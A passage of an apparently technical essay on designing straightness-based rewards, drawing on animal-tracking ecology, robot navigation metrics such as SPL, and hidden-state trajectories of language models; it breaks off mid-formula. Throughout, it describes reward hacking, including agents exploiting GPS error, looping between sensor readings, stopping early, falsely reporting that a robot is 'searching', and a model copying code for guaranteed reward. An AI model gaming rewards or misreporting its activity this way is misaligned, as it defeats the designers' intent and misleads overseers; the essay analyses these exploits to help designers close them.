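A researcher can compute the index over many windows instead of choosing one. *A new multi-scale measure for analysing animal movement data* (Postlethwaite, Brown and Dennis, 2013) introduced the Multi-Scale Straightness Index, which repeats the calculation for track segments of every possible duration. The scores show how straightness varies along the track and with the duration of the segment. Postlethwaite and colleagues argue that this reveals changes in behaviour that a single score can hide, and that it is much simpler to compute than statistical models of hidden behavioural states.

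The number of segments grows quickly with the length of the track. A track of 1,000 positions has 499,500 segments, one for each pair of start and end points. Using them all is manageable when analysing a recording, but in training a few well-spaced lengths are usually enough, because neighbouring lengths give almost the same score.

How much a desert ant appears to turn depends on the scale at which its path is measured. Wolf and colleagues measured the average change of direction between successive stretches of path in searching ants. It was close to 0 degrees for stretches of 4 centimetres, but for stretches of 6.4 metres it reached about 100 degrees in experienced ants looking for food and 110 degrees in ants looking for their nest. A random walk would level off at 90 degrees, so the higher values are a sign that the ants were also spiralling round the place where they expected the goal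 to be.

The researchers estimate that the underlying spiral of the nest searches turns 12 degrees per metre, or a full circle in about 30 metres. Without the random turns, that spiral would have a straightness score of about 0.95 over a 5-metre window.

When the ants were heading for a goal, the average change mostly stayed below 20 degrees. Beyond about 2.5 metres it shrank as the stretches grew longer, apparently because over long distances keeping to the overall direction mattered more than going round small obstacles. The two kinds of path look alike over 4 centimetres but are easy to tell apart over several metres. Wolf and colleagues chose 50 centimetres for detailed comparisons, well above their recording error of 10 to 20 centimetres but short enough to preserve small differences between searches.

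The pattern also appears in larger animals. In *Multi-scale movement syndromes for comparative analyses of animal movement patterns*, Kays, Hirsch and colleagues compared 46 animals from four fruit-eating mammal species that live in the same area. Individual steps differed only subtly between the species, but their daily paths fell into three distinct groups. Spider monkeys, for example, had straight daily paths, while kinkajous had winding ones. Looking only at individual steps would have missed most of this difference, just as rewarding an agent for each straight step would not detect a large loop.

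### First-passage time

Ecologists also measure how long an animal takes to leave the area around it. They draw a circle of radius r around a point on the path, and the first-passage time is how long the animal takes to get from that point to the edge. *Inferring detailed space use from movement paths* (Kapota, Dolev and Saltz, 2017) describes adding the first-passage times forwards and backwards from the point to get the residence time, which is the time between entering the circle and leaving it. According to *Path segmentation for beginners* (Edelhoff, Signer and Balkenhol, 2016), residence time can also include later returns to the same area.

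This measure has a sharp threshold for loops. An agent on a circle of radius 50 metres is never more than 100 metres from any earlier point of its path. If r is 100 metres, it reaches the edge after half a lap, or 157 metres of travel, but if r is 101 metres, it never does. An agent that shuttles along legs of length a never gets further than a from any earlier point, even when its average straightness is 0.95.

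To find the scale at which an animal searches, researchers calculate residence times for many radii and plot the variance of their logarithms against r. When the circle matches the size of the areas where the animal searches intensively, the times inside and outside those areas differ most and the curve peaks. The resulting scales vary enormously:

- *Using first-passage time to link behaviour and habitat in foraging paths* found search areas with an average radius of 42.6 metres for raccoons.
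- In *Scale-Dependent Habitat Use in a Long-Ranging Central Place Predator*, 22 of 26 yellow-nosed albatrosses searched at a scale of 130 kilometres, give or take 85.
- *Impact of Habitat-Specific GPS Positional Error on Detection of Movement Scales* reports main peaks between 575 and 1,675 metres for white-tailed deer, and a further peak between 3 and 6 kilometres in 32% of them.

The deer show that one animal can respond to its surroundings at more than one scale. Kapota and colleagues tested this in simulations. When the simulated animal searched within patches of food and then looked for another patch nearby, 29 of 30 runs produced between two and four peaks. When it searched only within patches, 25 of 30 runs produced one peak. They also cite earlier researchers who objected that the radius at the peak is not a reliable estimate of patch size when patches vary or the search takes certain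 forms.

A serious weakness of the method is that it can miss an agent that does nothing but circle at a steady speed. Kapota and colleagues found that when an animal spent its time evenly along its path, the curve had no peak except one at zero radius, caused by resting stops. The circling agent also spends its time evenly, so its residence times hardly vary and the curve may have no peak. The designer should therefore look at the residence times themselves. Residence time also rises when an agent slows down, so the distance travelled inside the circle is a better sign of looping.

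Rewarding first passage directly would create a new exploit. If the agent received a reward each time it got r metres from the place of its last reward, it could travel back and forth between two points r metres apart and collect a reward on every leg.

### A procedure for choosing windows

The calculations above suggest an order of work for a designer who has decided to reward straightness.

The designer can set the length of the longest window by estimating the largest feasible loop, which may be limited by the size of the room, the length of an episode or the layout of the rewards. If the window is twice the loop's width, the loop scores at most 0.5. For a circle with a radius of 50 metres, that means a window of 200 metres. The estimate can be too low, because an agent in training may discover a larger loop than any the designer has seen. The rule may also be useless in a small room,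 because even the best possible path scores 0.5 or less if the window is twice as long as the room's diagonal.

**The shortest window should depend on the manoeuvres the task needs.** If a robot enters a dead end 5 metres deep, at right angles to its route, and backs out, it scores 0 in a 10-metre window that covers just this detour, 0.8 in a 50-metre window centred on it, and 0.95 in a 200-metre window. A window several times longer than an ordinary detour therefore gives only a small penalty for it, but the penalty is just as small for a single unnecessary detour of the same size.

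**It helps to use a few windows between those limits.** The longest window is enough to reveal a small loop that the agent keeps repeating, but shorter ones give earlier feedback that is easier to connect with a particular turn. Lengths of 50, 100 and 200 metres would suit the bicycle. Loops much larger than the longest window still earn a high reward. For example, a shuttle with legs of 1,000 metres averages at least 0.90 in all three windows.

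**Combine the scores.** The program can take the lowest score or a weighted average. For the circles and the shuttle, the scores in the table are averages over time. The corner and the dead end have their scores at a single moment, when all three windows are centred on them:

| Path | 50 m | 100 m | 200 m | Lowest | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, radius 20 m | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
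| Circle, radius 50 m | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Shuttle, legs of 100 m | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Right-angle corner | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dead end, 5 m deep | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

With equal weights, the larger circle scores better than a necessary corner. Taking the lowest window score reverses that order, and so does giving half the weight to the longest window, which lowers the circle's score to 0.68. With the minimum, however, one poor window determines the whole score, so the agent gains nothing by improving its path at the other scales. A weighted average rewards every improvement, but high scores in the short windows can partly offset a large loop. Under either rule, a single necessary U-turn can briefly score as badly as a shuttle, so the designer should judge looping by scores that stay low over a long stretch.

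A program that uses fixed blocks can randomize their boundaries by leaving a random gap of up to one window before each block. The agent that turned round every 50 metres then has an expected score of 0.5 instead of 1. One random shift at the start of an episode is not enough, because an agent that remembers when its first score arrived could work out where the later blocks begin. The program should also hide the start of each block from the agent, which could otherwise still time its turns. Random gaps make the reward noisier, since the same path earns different scores on different attempts. A sliding window needs no random gaps, but each turn affects many successive scores, and the agent needs a record of its recent path to predict them.

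## Correcting for sampling interval and position error

The calculations so far assume a complete record of the agent's path. In practice, the program estimates L by joining recorded positions with straight lines. If the sampling interval (the time between recorded positions) is long, these lines cut corners, so L is too short and S too high. Errors in the recorded positions add movement that never happened, which makes L too long and S too low.

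### Cutting corners

Suppose an agent rides round a circle of radius R while a program records k evenly spaced positions per lap. Each line between neighbouring positions has length 2R sin(π/k), so the recorded length is this share of the true one:

k sin(π/k)/π

With four recorded positions per lap, the measured distance is 90% of the true distance, and with two it is 64%. With one, every recorded point is the same, so the agent seems not to have moved.

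If the window starts and ends at recorded positions, D is still correct, so all the error in S comes from L. Half a lap has a true score of 0.64, but it scores 0.71 with four recorded positions per lap. With two per lap it scores 1, because the recorded path is a single straight line across the circle.

The loss can be large in real tracks. *Extensive daily movement rates measured in territorial arctic foxes* describes three foxes whose collars recorded a position every 30 seconds. When the researchers kept only one position every 4 minutes, the calculated daily distance fell to 65% of the original, and with one position an hour it fell to 33%.

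Sparse sampling shortens the measured length of winding paths more than that of straight ones. Schoombie, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *The efficiency of detecting seabird behaviour from movement patterns*, tracked albatrosses and petrels at one-second intervals and classed flights with a straightness index above 0.75 as straight. When they thinned the tracks to intervals longer than a minute, the distances were on average 11% too short for straight flights and 40% too short for winding ones. If D stays the same, a 40% loss of length raises a score from 0.45 to 0.75, the threshold for a straight flight. Sparse sampling therefore inflates the scores of winding paths most, and these are the paths a straightness reward should discourage.

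### False movement

Recording more often reduces this error but makes position error more important. Ranacher, Brunauer and colleagues (2015), in *Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are*, proved that random position error makes the measured distance between two points too long on average, except in special cases such as identical errors at both points. If the error has standard deviation σ on each axis, and the errors of the two readings have correlation ρ, their formula becomes

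average squared measured distance = d² + 4σ²(1 − ρ)

where d is the true distance. The errors do not average out, because an error in any direction other than along the path makes the line longer.

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and normally distributed, a motionless agent appears to move an average of √π × σ, or about 1.77σ, between readings. With σ = 10 centimetres and ten readings a second, it would appear to travel 6.4 kilometres in an hour.

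A moving agent is affected less if its steps are long compared with the error. These are the scores of an agent that walks in a perfectly straight line, over a path long enough for the error in D to be negligible:

| True distance between readings | Average measured distance | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1.99σ | 0.50 |
| 1.41σ | 2.19σ | 0.65 |
| 2σ | 2.56σ | 0.78 |
| 5σ | 5.20σ | 0.96 |

GPS errors are usually not independent. Ranacher and colleagues had a pedestrian walk 25 times round a square in an empty car park and record a position at markers one metre apart. According to the technology site Motherboard, distances of 1 metre measured 1.2 metres on average, and distances of 5 metres measured 5.6. With independent errors of 3 metres on each axis, the value the researchers assumed for the device, 1 metre would have measured about 5.4 metres. Readings a few seconds apart had nearly the same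 error, which largely cancelled when the researchers subtracted one position from the other. The overestimate grew when they compared readings from different circuits, minutes apart. The table above is therefore too pessimistic for GPS readings taken in quick succession, and more realistic for a sensor whose error changes with every reading.

Position error also distorts direction. Hurford (2009), in *GPS Measurement Error Gives Rise to Spurious 180° Turning Angles*, hung a GPS collar between two stakes for a month and recorded its position every two hours. The stationary collar seemed to move, and its most likely turn was a complete reversal. Because the readings scatter around the true position, the readings before and after one that lands to the east are both likely to be further west, so the track appears to double back. For the same reason, the collar seemed to keep heading towards a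 fixed point, the centre of the scatter.

### The two errors together

The next table combines the formulas for a circle with a radius of 20 metres, assuming independent errors of 1 metre on each axis:

| Readings per lap | Measured length as a share of the true length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 16 | 101% |
| 32 | 107% |
| 64 | 129% |
| 128 | 202% |

The errors nearly cancel at between 8 and 16 readings per lap. But that range depends on the size of the loop, the agent's speed and the accuracy of the sensor, so a sampling rate that suits one loop will be wrong for another.

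Noonan, Fleming and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-insensitive estimation of speed and distance traveled from animal tracking data*, found the same pattern in simulated animals. They generated ten-day tracks, added position errors of 10 metres and reduced the number of readings in stages from 4,096 a day to 8. Adding up the straight lines between readings overestimated the distance at high sampling rates and underestimated it at low ones. The estimate was accurate only in a narrow range between them.

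They then compared this method with their own estimator on two real animals:

| Animal | Sampling | Sum of straight lines | Noonan and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood turtle | Every hour for 42 days | 12.8 km | 0.86 km (95% interval 0.57 to 1.15) |
| White-nosed coati | Every 15 minutes for 41 days | 97.9 km | 79.5 km (95% interval 77.2 to 81.8) |

The turtle moved less than a metre in a typical hour, while the median position error was about 15 metres, so nearly all of its apparent travel was noise. At the full sampling rate, the coati's sum was 23% above the estimate, but thinning the data cut the sum by more than half. The same animal's track can therefore seem too long or too short depending on the sampling interval.

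To estimate path length, the researchers first measure the tracker's error by leaving a device in a fixed place. Holding that error constant, they fit several models of continuous movement and select the one that best describes the data. They then simulate many detailed paths consistent with both the model and the recorded positions, and average their lengths. The spread of the simulated lengths gives a confidence interval, which simply adding up the straight-line distances between recorded positions does not.

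How well the method works depends on the sampling interval relative to τ, the timescale over which the animal tends to keep its speed and direction. The correlation between an animal's velocity now and its velocity t later falls as e^(−t/τ), so only 5% is left after 3τ. Noonan and colleagues argue that no method can estimate the distance travelled at sampling intervals longer than 3τ, and they recommend an interval no longer than τ. They also found that fitting the movement model without accounting for position error gave worse results than the simple sum.

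Their simulated animals moved according to one of the models the estimator can fit, which gave it an advantage. In *Camera traps and GPS telemetry can provide similar estimates of daily travel*, Osinga, de Knegt and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, simulating animals whose rest periods and daily rhythms did not fully match the model. Continuous-time models still estimated daily distance with limited bias if the readings were frequent enough and the researchers corrected for GPS error, but adding up the straight lines between readings did not.

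### How much error is too much

Bradshaw, Sims and Hays (2007), in *Measurement error causes scale-dependent threshold erosion of biological signals*, looked for the point at which error hides the pattern of movement. They simulated year-long tracks made of many short steps and a few long ones, and added the errors of common tracking devices. The measures they tested deteriorated sharply at these thresholds:

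| Longest daily step | Error at which the pattern broke down |
|---|---|
| 1 km | About 0.07 km |
| 10 km | About 1.3 km |
| 100 km | About 10 km |

The threshold is roughly a tenth of the longest step at each scale. This is only a rough guide for a straightness reward, because Bradshaw and colleagues tested step-length patterns, fractal dimension and first-passage time, not S. The rule is also based on the longest step, and most steps in these tracks were much shorter.

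Error can make a path appear more or less winding, depending on the measure. In these simulations, large errors pushed the fractal dimension towards 1, the value for a straight line, because they hid the many small steps that made the paths winding. A designer who changes the measure therefore has to check the direction of the bias again.

Taking one position every three days largely restored the step-length pattern when errors were about 10 kilometres and daily steps were up to 100 kilometres. Trackers that infer position from daylight have much larger errors, and for them even intervals of 10 to 14 days restored the pattern only partly.

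### Why the errors matter more in a reward

An ecologist can measure these biases once and allow for them, but an agent in training can learn to exploit them. None of these tracking studies trained an agent, so I deduced the following exploits from the formulas.

An agent can raise its score by moving faster. If a sensor with independent errors of 3 metres takes a reading every second, an agent that travels in a straight line scores 0.50 at 3 metres per second and 0.78 at 6 metres per second on the same route. On a circle, doubling the speed can reduce the readings from four per lap to two, which raises the score for half a lap from 0.71 to 1. The agent would learn to move faster, which could be dangerous for a robot near people.

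Some programs record only one position per action, so an agent that can choose how far each action moves it can hide a detour inside a single long action. A language model has similar control over how much reasoning goes into each step.

The score can be much too high when an agent loops between readings. Suppose an agent completes 1.05 laps of a circle with a 20-metre radius between one reading and the next. Each recorded point is only a twentieth of a lap beyond the previous one, so the agent appears to move slowly along the curve. Over five intervals, the recorded path is 31 metres long and scores 0.90, but the agent has travelled 660 metres and its true score is 0.04.

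Suppose a program awards one point per metre of apparent approach to a distant goal and deducts nothing for retreat. If position errors are independent, a motionless agent earns σ/√π, or about 0.56σ points, per reading. This is a looping exploit that requires no movement. Rewarding the difference in potential removes the gain, because an error that makes the agent seem closer to the goal in one reading counts against it in the next.

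An agent could increase its reward by travelling where the sensor works badly. Noonan and colleagues found that the total straight-line distance between position readings fell as they randomly deleted more readings. If the reward favours short paths, an agent could therefore benefit from taking a winding route where the signal often drops out. If the reward is for distance covered, it could instead stay near tall buildings, where reflected signals make GPS less accurate and add false movement.

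### Corrections and their limits

In a simulator, the program can read the agent's exact position at every physics step, whatever the agent's own sensors report. This removes the position error and nearly all of the sampling error. At 100 positions a second, the measured path of a bicycle moving at 5 metres per second on the 20-metre circle would be about 0.03 millimetres too short per lap. However, the record then includes every small movement of the chosen point. For example, a walking robot's body sways from side to side, which adds to L even when the robot's route is straight.

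A real robot can measure L separately from position. Schoombie and colleagues used the speed readings of their GPS devices, which come from the Doppler shift of the satellite signal and do not depend on position error. Ranacher and colleagues used the rotation of a car's drive axle, though wheels can slip. An error in D can still push S above 1, so the program should cap S at 1.

Smoothing the track reduces false movement but cannot restore the corners that sparse sampling missed. Noonan and colleagues found that smoothed tracks were still too short at long intervals. McLean warns that too much smoothing may erase short stops. In a reward, too much smoothing could also erase loops, because a moving average that spans exactly one lap puts a circling agent at the centre of its circle the whole time.

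Resampling places new points along the recorded track a constant distance apart, which reduces the advantage of moving faster. There is no clear rule for choosing that distance. McLean notes that a short one leaves neighbouring steps strongly correlated and a long one loses information. Resampling also changes the distribution of turning angles, and Codling and colleagues point out that measures based on those angles therefore need corrected formulas.

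A minimum movement makes the program ignore a new position until it is far enough from the last one counted. Hurford's calculations suggested a minimum of 20 metres for a GPS collar, nearly five times the standard deviation of its error. On a wolf's track, this removed the false reversals but kept only 1,745 of 3,210 turning angles. A minimum also lets an agent in training move without the movement being counted. If the minimum is 15 metres, an agent can circle at a radius of 7 metres and add nothing to L, except when there is an occasional large error.

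The designer should also keep the sampling out of the agent's control. The program can take readings by its own clock instead of once per action, and vary the interval at random so that the agent cannot time its laps to match the readings. When a reading is missing, the program should not assume that the agent moved in a straight line. Random timing does not help if the agent can complete many laps in the shortest interval, so the agent's top speed limits how far apart the readings can be.

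These requirements can conflict. To keep each error below about 4% with independent noise, the agent should move at least 5σ between readings, and the program should take at least eight readings per lap. Meeting both requires a lap at least 40σ long, which for a circle means a radius of at least about 6.4σ, or 19 metres when σ is 3 metres. To measure smaller loops reliably, the designer needs a more accurate sensor or a separate measurement of speed.

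## Preventing early stopping, wrong directions and refused detours

Even with a suitable window and accurate positions, the straightness index S does not depend on how far the agent went, where the goal is or whether something blocks the way. This lets an agent score well by stopping early, going the wrong way or refusing a necessary detour, so straightness works better as one reward term among several.

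### A straightness term that worked

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved neural networks to drive Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across, through a closed corridor. Each of the 80 networks in a generation controlled the real robot for 24 seconds. The program then made more copies of the networks with higher scores, adding random changes. It averaged this score over the run:

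fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average speed at which the wheels turn, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three run from 0 to 1. Each factor closes an exploit that another would leave open:

| Factor | What it discourages | How a robot could maximize this factor alone |
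|---|---|---|
| V (speed) | Standing still | Spin in place at full speed |
| 1 − √Δv (straightness) | Spinning and tight circles | Stand still |
| 1 − i (distance from obstacles) | Driving close to walls | Stand still in an open space |

Multiplying the factors gives a score of 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 to a robot that stands still in the open, and 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 to one that spins there at full speed. Averaging the three factors instead would give both robots 0.67.

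In the first generations, most robots spun in place. The best ones crept straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second, covering less than their own diameter in a whole run. But creeping scored slightly more than spinning, so selection could favour it. By about the 50th generation, the best robots drove smooth laps without touching the walls. Their top speed settled at 48 millimetres per second, although the motors could reach 80. The sensors updated only every 0.3 seconds, and faster robots would often have hit a wall before detecting it.

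The straightness factor compares the wheel speeds at each moment, so its window is only about 14 millimetres of travel at top speed. It stopped the robots from spinning but not from driving laps, even though a full lap would have an S of 0. Laps suited the task, which was to keep moving.

The formula also gives the same score for driving forwards and backwards. The robots came to drive mainly in the direction that six of their eight sensors faced, because those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners. In a task with a goal, a designer could not rely on the robot's body to determine the direction.

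In a second experiment, described in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada left out the straightness factor. They noted that a robot could then score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. But they also gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and a place to recharge it. Runs could last up to 150 steps, so a robot that only spun would run out of power a third of the way through. The robots learned to return to the charger periodically, though the formula had no term for the charger.

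### What a high S leaves open

Suppose a program gives the agent S as its reward once, at the end of an episode. A one-step path always scores 1, the highest possible score. If the agent takes a second step of equal length at 20 degrees to the first, S falls to 0.98. An agent with imperfect steering therefore does best to stop after one step.

Adding S to the reward on every step encourages the agent to keep riding rather than stop early. With γ = 0.99, a straight ride that never ends is worth 100 points, so the agent would ride past a goal worth much less. Deducting 1 − S on every step instead brings back early stopping, because no step can then earn points. If a crash ends the episode, crashing at once may lose fewer points than travelling.

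Unlike S, goal efficiency (the reduction in distance to the goal divided by L) penalizes a straight path away from the goal. But a single step towards the goal still scores 1.

Obstacles make both S and goal efficiency misleading. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away, a wall stands halfway, and the only opening is about 14 metres to one side, so the shortest way round is 30 metres. Both measures give 10/30 = 0.33 to an agent that takes this route, and 1 to an agent that walks 5 metres to the wall and stops.

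Multiplying S by the displacement D, much as Khepera's formula multiplies straightness by speed, gives the agent a reason to keep moving. But the successful route then scores 3.3, while stopping at the wall scores 5 and walking 100 metres in the opposite direction scores 100.

### Paying for efficiency only on success

Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) deals with all three exploits by changing both the condition for payment and the standard of comparison:

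SPL = success × L*/max(L, L*)

Success is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and L* is the length of the shortest feasible path. An agent that stops early or goes the wrong way scores 0. A necessary detour does not lower the score, because L* includes it, so the 30-metre route round the wall scores 1.

*Embodied-Navigator* trains an agent to follow spoken-style directions through buildings, using SPL along with separate rewards for success, approaching the target, avoiding collisions and stopping correctly. On a standard test in unfamiliar buildings, this training raised the success rate from 55.7% to 66.2% and average SPL from 50.3% to 58.8%.

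Dividing the average SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs, which was 0.90 before this training and 0.89 after it. The agent reached more goals, but its successful routes were no closer to the shortest path. The SPL term may still have affected efficiency, because the additional successes may have come from harder routes.

SPL gives no guidance to an agent that keeps failing, since every failure scores 0. An agent trained on whole-trajectory rewards alone succeeded in 59.3% of runs. Adding rewards for individual steps raised this to 63.4%, and a method that favoured promising actions early in training raised it to 66.2%. The fully trained agent still had trouble knowing when to stop, because it came close enough to the target at some point in 74.5% of runs but did not finish there in about 8% of all runs.

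Computing SPL requires a success signal and the length of the shortest path. A simulator can supply both. *Embodied-Navigator* notes that training on a physical robot would require labelled endpoints, human feedback or a reliable learned judge of success.

SPL also ignores time and rotation, so an agent can wait or spin in place without lowering its score. The shortest path may pass very close to obstacles, so an agent that keeps a safe distance can lose points.

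### Partial credit for the remaining distance

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to write out paths through mazes of 17 by 17 cells. Their reward has one half for progress and one half for an efficient solution:

reward = ½ × (L* − d)/L* + ½ × success × L*/L

Here d is the length of the shortest route from the agent's final cell to the goal. The program counts negative progress as 0, and a path that runs into a wall gets no reward.

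The next table applies the measures to the wall example. The maze reward assumes that the agent stops just short of the wall:

| Path | S | Goal efficiency | SPL | Maze reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m towards the goal, then stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 m to the wall, then stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 m away from the goal, then stop | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m to the opening, then stop | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
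| 30 m to the goal by the shortest route | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 m to the goal by a longer route | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

At the opening, the agent has completed half the route but is further from the goal in a straight line than when it started, so its goal efficiency is negative. The maze reward gives it 0.25, because d is measured along the corridors. At the wall, the agent is 5 metres from the goal in a straight line but still has 29 metres to walk, so the maze reward gives it almost nothing.

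This reward requires a complete map and still permits some loops. In a failed attempt, the reward depends only on the final cell, so the agent can circle any number of times before stopping without penalty. In a successful attempt, wandering reduces the reward by at most half.

Partial credit can also encourage an agent to stop early. At the halfway point, the agent can stop and keep 0.25. If it goes on, it gets 1 for reaching the goal by the shortest route and 0 for hitting a wall. An agent that maximizes its average reward should stop if its chance of finishing is below 25%. After four-fifths of the route, the threshold rises to 40%.

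The training method also affects whether an agent learns to finish. Ramasubramanian and colleagues started with a model that found a shortest path in about 0.02% of attempts. Its success rate hardly rose with GRPO, even with 256 attempts per maze, but it learned from only 16 with their own method, TailRL. TailRL gives extra weight to rare high rewards, so a reward level that only one of 16 attempts reaches counts 16 times as much, per unit of reward, as a level that all of them reach. The model's paths grew longer under TailRL but stayed about the same length under GRPO.

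The same researchers found a clearer case of settling for a safe reward when they trained a model to speed up programs. A correct rewrite earned a reward equal to its speed-up over the original, and an incorrect one earned 0, so copying the original program always earned 1. With GRPO, the model learned to copy, and its average reward levelled off just below 1. With TailRL, it took more risks and averaged 2.92. Guaranteed credit for stopping partway could hold back a navigation agent in the same way.

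### Following a reference line

A designer who knows the route can reward movement along it. Bouton, Hasseler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning All-Terrain Locomotion for a Planetary Rover with Actively Articulated Suspension*, used this reward for a 75-kilogram, four-wheeled rover:

reward = 2Δs/Δt − 0.1δ² − 0.0001|τ|

Δs is the distance moved along a straight reference line since the last decision, and Δt is the half-second between decisions. δ is the sideways distance from that line in metres, and τ is the torque in one joint of the suspension. The last term discourages the rover from wasting energy.

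For safety during testing, Bouton and colleagues limited the rover to 0.2 metres per second, so it can earn at most 0.4 points per decision. It earns nothing by standing still on the line, and Δs is negative when it moves back. Without discounting, the gains and losses along the line cancel on any closed loop, and the other two terms can only subtract points, so the rover can't gain points by looping.

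But the rover would not take a large detour. Two metres from the line, the sideways penalty is 0.4 points per decision, which cancels the reward for driving at the speed limit. On the route round the wall, the penalty would reach 20 points at the opening. The whole trip would earn the rover 40 points for progress and lose it about 2,000 for deviation, while driving to the wall and stopping would leave it with 20.

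Small detours still reduce the reward only slightly. If the rover swerves by half a metre over a 4-metre stretch, it loses about 0.3 of the 16 points it earns there. This suited the task, because Bouton and colleagues wanted the rover to cross difficult ground instead of avoiding it. The real rover drove over rock fields, sand ripples and a step as high as its wheels. Whoever draws the line has to route it around any obstacle the rover can't cross.

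A reward for progress along a line also needs an endpoint. The rover's formula keeps rewarding progress past any goal, although in training each trial ended after 30 or 60 seconds, or earlier if the rover reached the edge of the map.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morphology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion*, included the target in the reward for a rolling robot made of rods and elastic cables. The reward is the change, at each step, in

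P = 50a × exp(−b²/2σ²) − 50d

where a is the displacement along the line from the start to the target, b is the sideways deviation, and d is the distance to the target. The constant σ sets how much deviation the designer tolerates. When b equals σ, the first term is 61% of its value on the line. Because the reward is a difference in P, any closed loop returns what it earned, apart from the effect of discounting.

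On the line, each metre towards the target earns 100 points, 50 from each term. Beyond the target, the first term still adds 50 points per metre, but the second subtracts 50, so the only penalty for rolling straight past the target is a small one for using the motors. If the episode does not end when the robot reaches the target, the designer can fix this by giving the second term more weight than the first.

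### Charging for each step

A step cost requires only a signal of success, not a map, line or goal position. Suppose the agent moves 1 metre and loses 1 point per step, and earns G points at the goal. In the wall example, it earns G − 30 by the shortest route and G − 45 by the longer one, so it prefers the shorter. Unlike SPL, the step cost also penalises waiting and spinning.

The agent can save points by giving up. If it can end the episode without penalty, and early in training it has a 5% chance of reaching the goal in 30 steps, trying raises its expected score only if G exceeds 600. One remedy is to deduct a point for each unused step when an episode ends in failure. With a limit of 200 steps, the agent then loses 200 points in every failed episode, whether it gives up at once or keeps trying until the end.

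Discounting a single reward at the goal has a similar effect without creating an incentive to quit. At γ = 0.99, the reward keeps 74% of its value after 30 steps and 64% after 45. All failures again earn the same reward, so discounting does not help an untrained agent that never reaches the goal. If the designer has a map, potential-based shaping with the remaining route length can help such an agent without changing the best policy.

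### Tasks where a winding path is right

In a maze, a low S may reflect only the position of the walls. Ramasubramanian and colleagues placed the start and goal in opposite corners. If an agent can move only along rows and columns, no complete route between them can score above 0.71, even in an empty grid, whereas a single move scores 1.

Exploration lowers even a score that accounts for walls. Suppose the goal is in one of two rooms, each 10 metres from the start in opposite directions, and the agent cannot know which. If it guesses correctly, its SPL is 1. If not, it walks 30 metres and scores 0.33. The best possible average is 0.67, and an average near 1 would require the agent to know where the goal is before observing it.

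Animals also have good reasons to take winding paths. Food often occurs in patches, and many predators travel fairly directly between patches, then slow down and turn more within them. Ecologists call this area-restricted search. *Fractal landscape method* compares it to looking for a watch lost in a field, where the searcher zigzags only to cover the ground.

Two agents on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each 1 metre wide, illustrate the difference. One goes up and down the rows like a lawnmower and visits every cell in 99 moves. The other spends 99 moves going back and forth along a single row:

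| Measure | Lawnmower path | Back and forth in one row |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 99 m | 99 m |
| Net displacement | 9 m | 9 m |
| S | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sinuosity (corrected formula) | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Cells visited | 100 | 10 |

S cannot distinguish them, and sinuosity barely does. *Fractal landscape method* gives the more extreme example of an animal that reverses at every step. Its path is highly sinuous but has the lowest possible fractal dimension, because it covers no area.

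The method therefore computes fractal dimension in a window along the track and treats the peaks as search areas. In simulated tracks with accurate positions, it found 98.7% of the 456 search areas. When the tracks had the errors and gaps typical of satellite tags, it missed 9.6% of the areas in tracks like those of albatrosses and 16.3% in tracks like those of elephant seals.

The method found nine search areas on the track of a real Laysan albatross. The most intensive searching was along a food-rich boundary between ocean waters, 1,700 to 2,000 kilometres north of the colony. A reward for straight paths would have penalized the bird most there, where it had the best reason to search.

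Fractal dimension is still a poor reward for search, because an agent that covers the same square twice finds nothing new the second time, yet its path keeps the same dimension. The reward for first visits to cells avoids this problem if the program identifies cells by position. If it rewards unfamiliar views instead, a scene that keeps changing can count as new every time. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the video game Pokémon Red that was rewarded for new sights and kept collecting reward from flowers instead of catching Pokémon.

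Many tasks combine travel and search. A rescue robot should drive directly to a building and then look in every room. The designer can reward progress along the route until the robot arrives, then reward the first visit to each room. The program should switch rewards when the robot enters the building, not when the robot reports that it is searching. Otherwise the robot could avoid the penalty for a winding route by reporting that it is searching during the whole trip.

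## Scoring the shape of a language model's reasoning

Unlike a robot, reasoning has no position that a sensor can measure, so a program must turn the text into a series of points before it can score the argument's shape. The method it uses can affect the score as much as the argument itself.

### From text to path

While a language model writes, it computes a hidden state for every token. This is a list of numbers (3,584 in one common model of about 7 billion parameters) that represents the text so far. A program can treat the list as the coordinates of a point.

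StaRPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, divides an answer into K steps and averages the hidden states of the tokens in each step. The averages h₁, h₂, …, h_K form the embedding trajectory, and the move into step k is Δh_k = h_k − h_{k−1}. The method computes two scores from this path:

path efficiency = ‖h_K − h₁‖ / (‖h₂ − h₁‖ + … + ‖h_K − h_{K−1}‖ + ε)

direction score = average of cos(Δh_k, Δh_{k−1})

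The double bars mean the length of a vector. Path efficiency is the straightness index with a tiny constant ε added to the path length. The direction score is the mean cosine of the turning angles, which is 1 for a path that never turns and −1 for one that reverses at every step. This mean also appears in the formula for sinuosity.

An L-shaped path with equal arms has a path efficiency of 0.71, but its direction score is 0 because its only turn is a right angle.

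The training reward is

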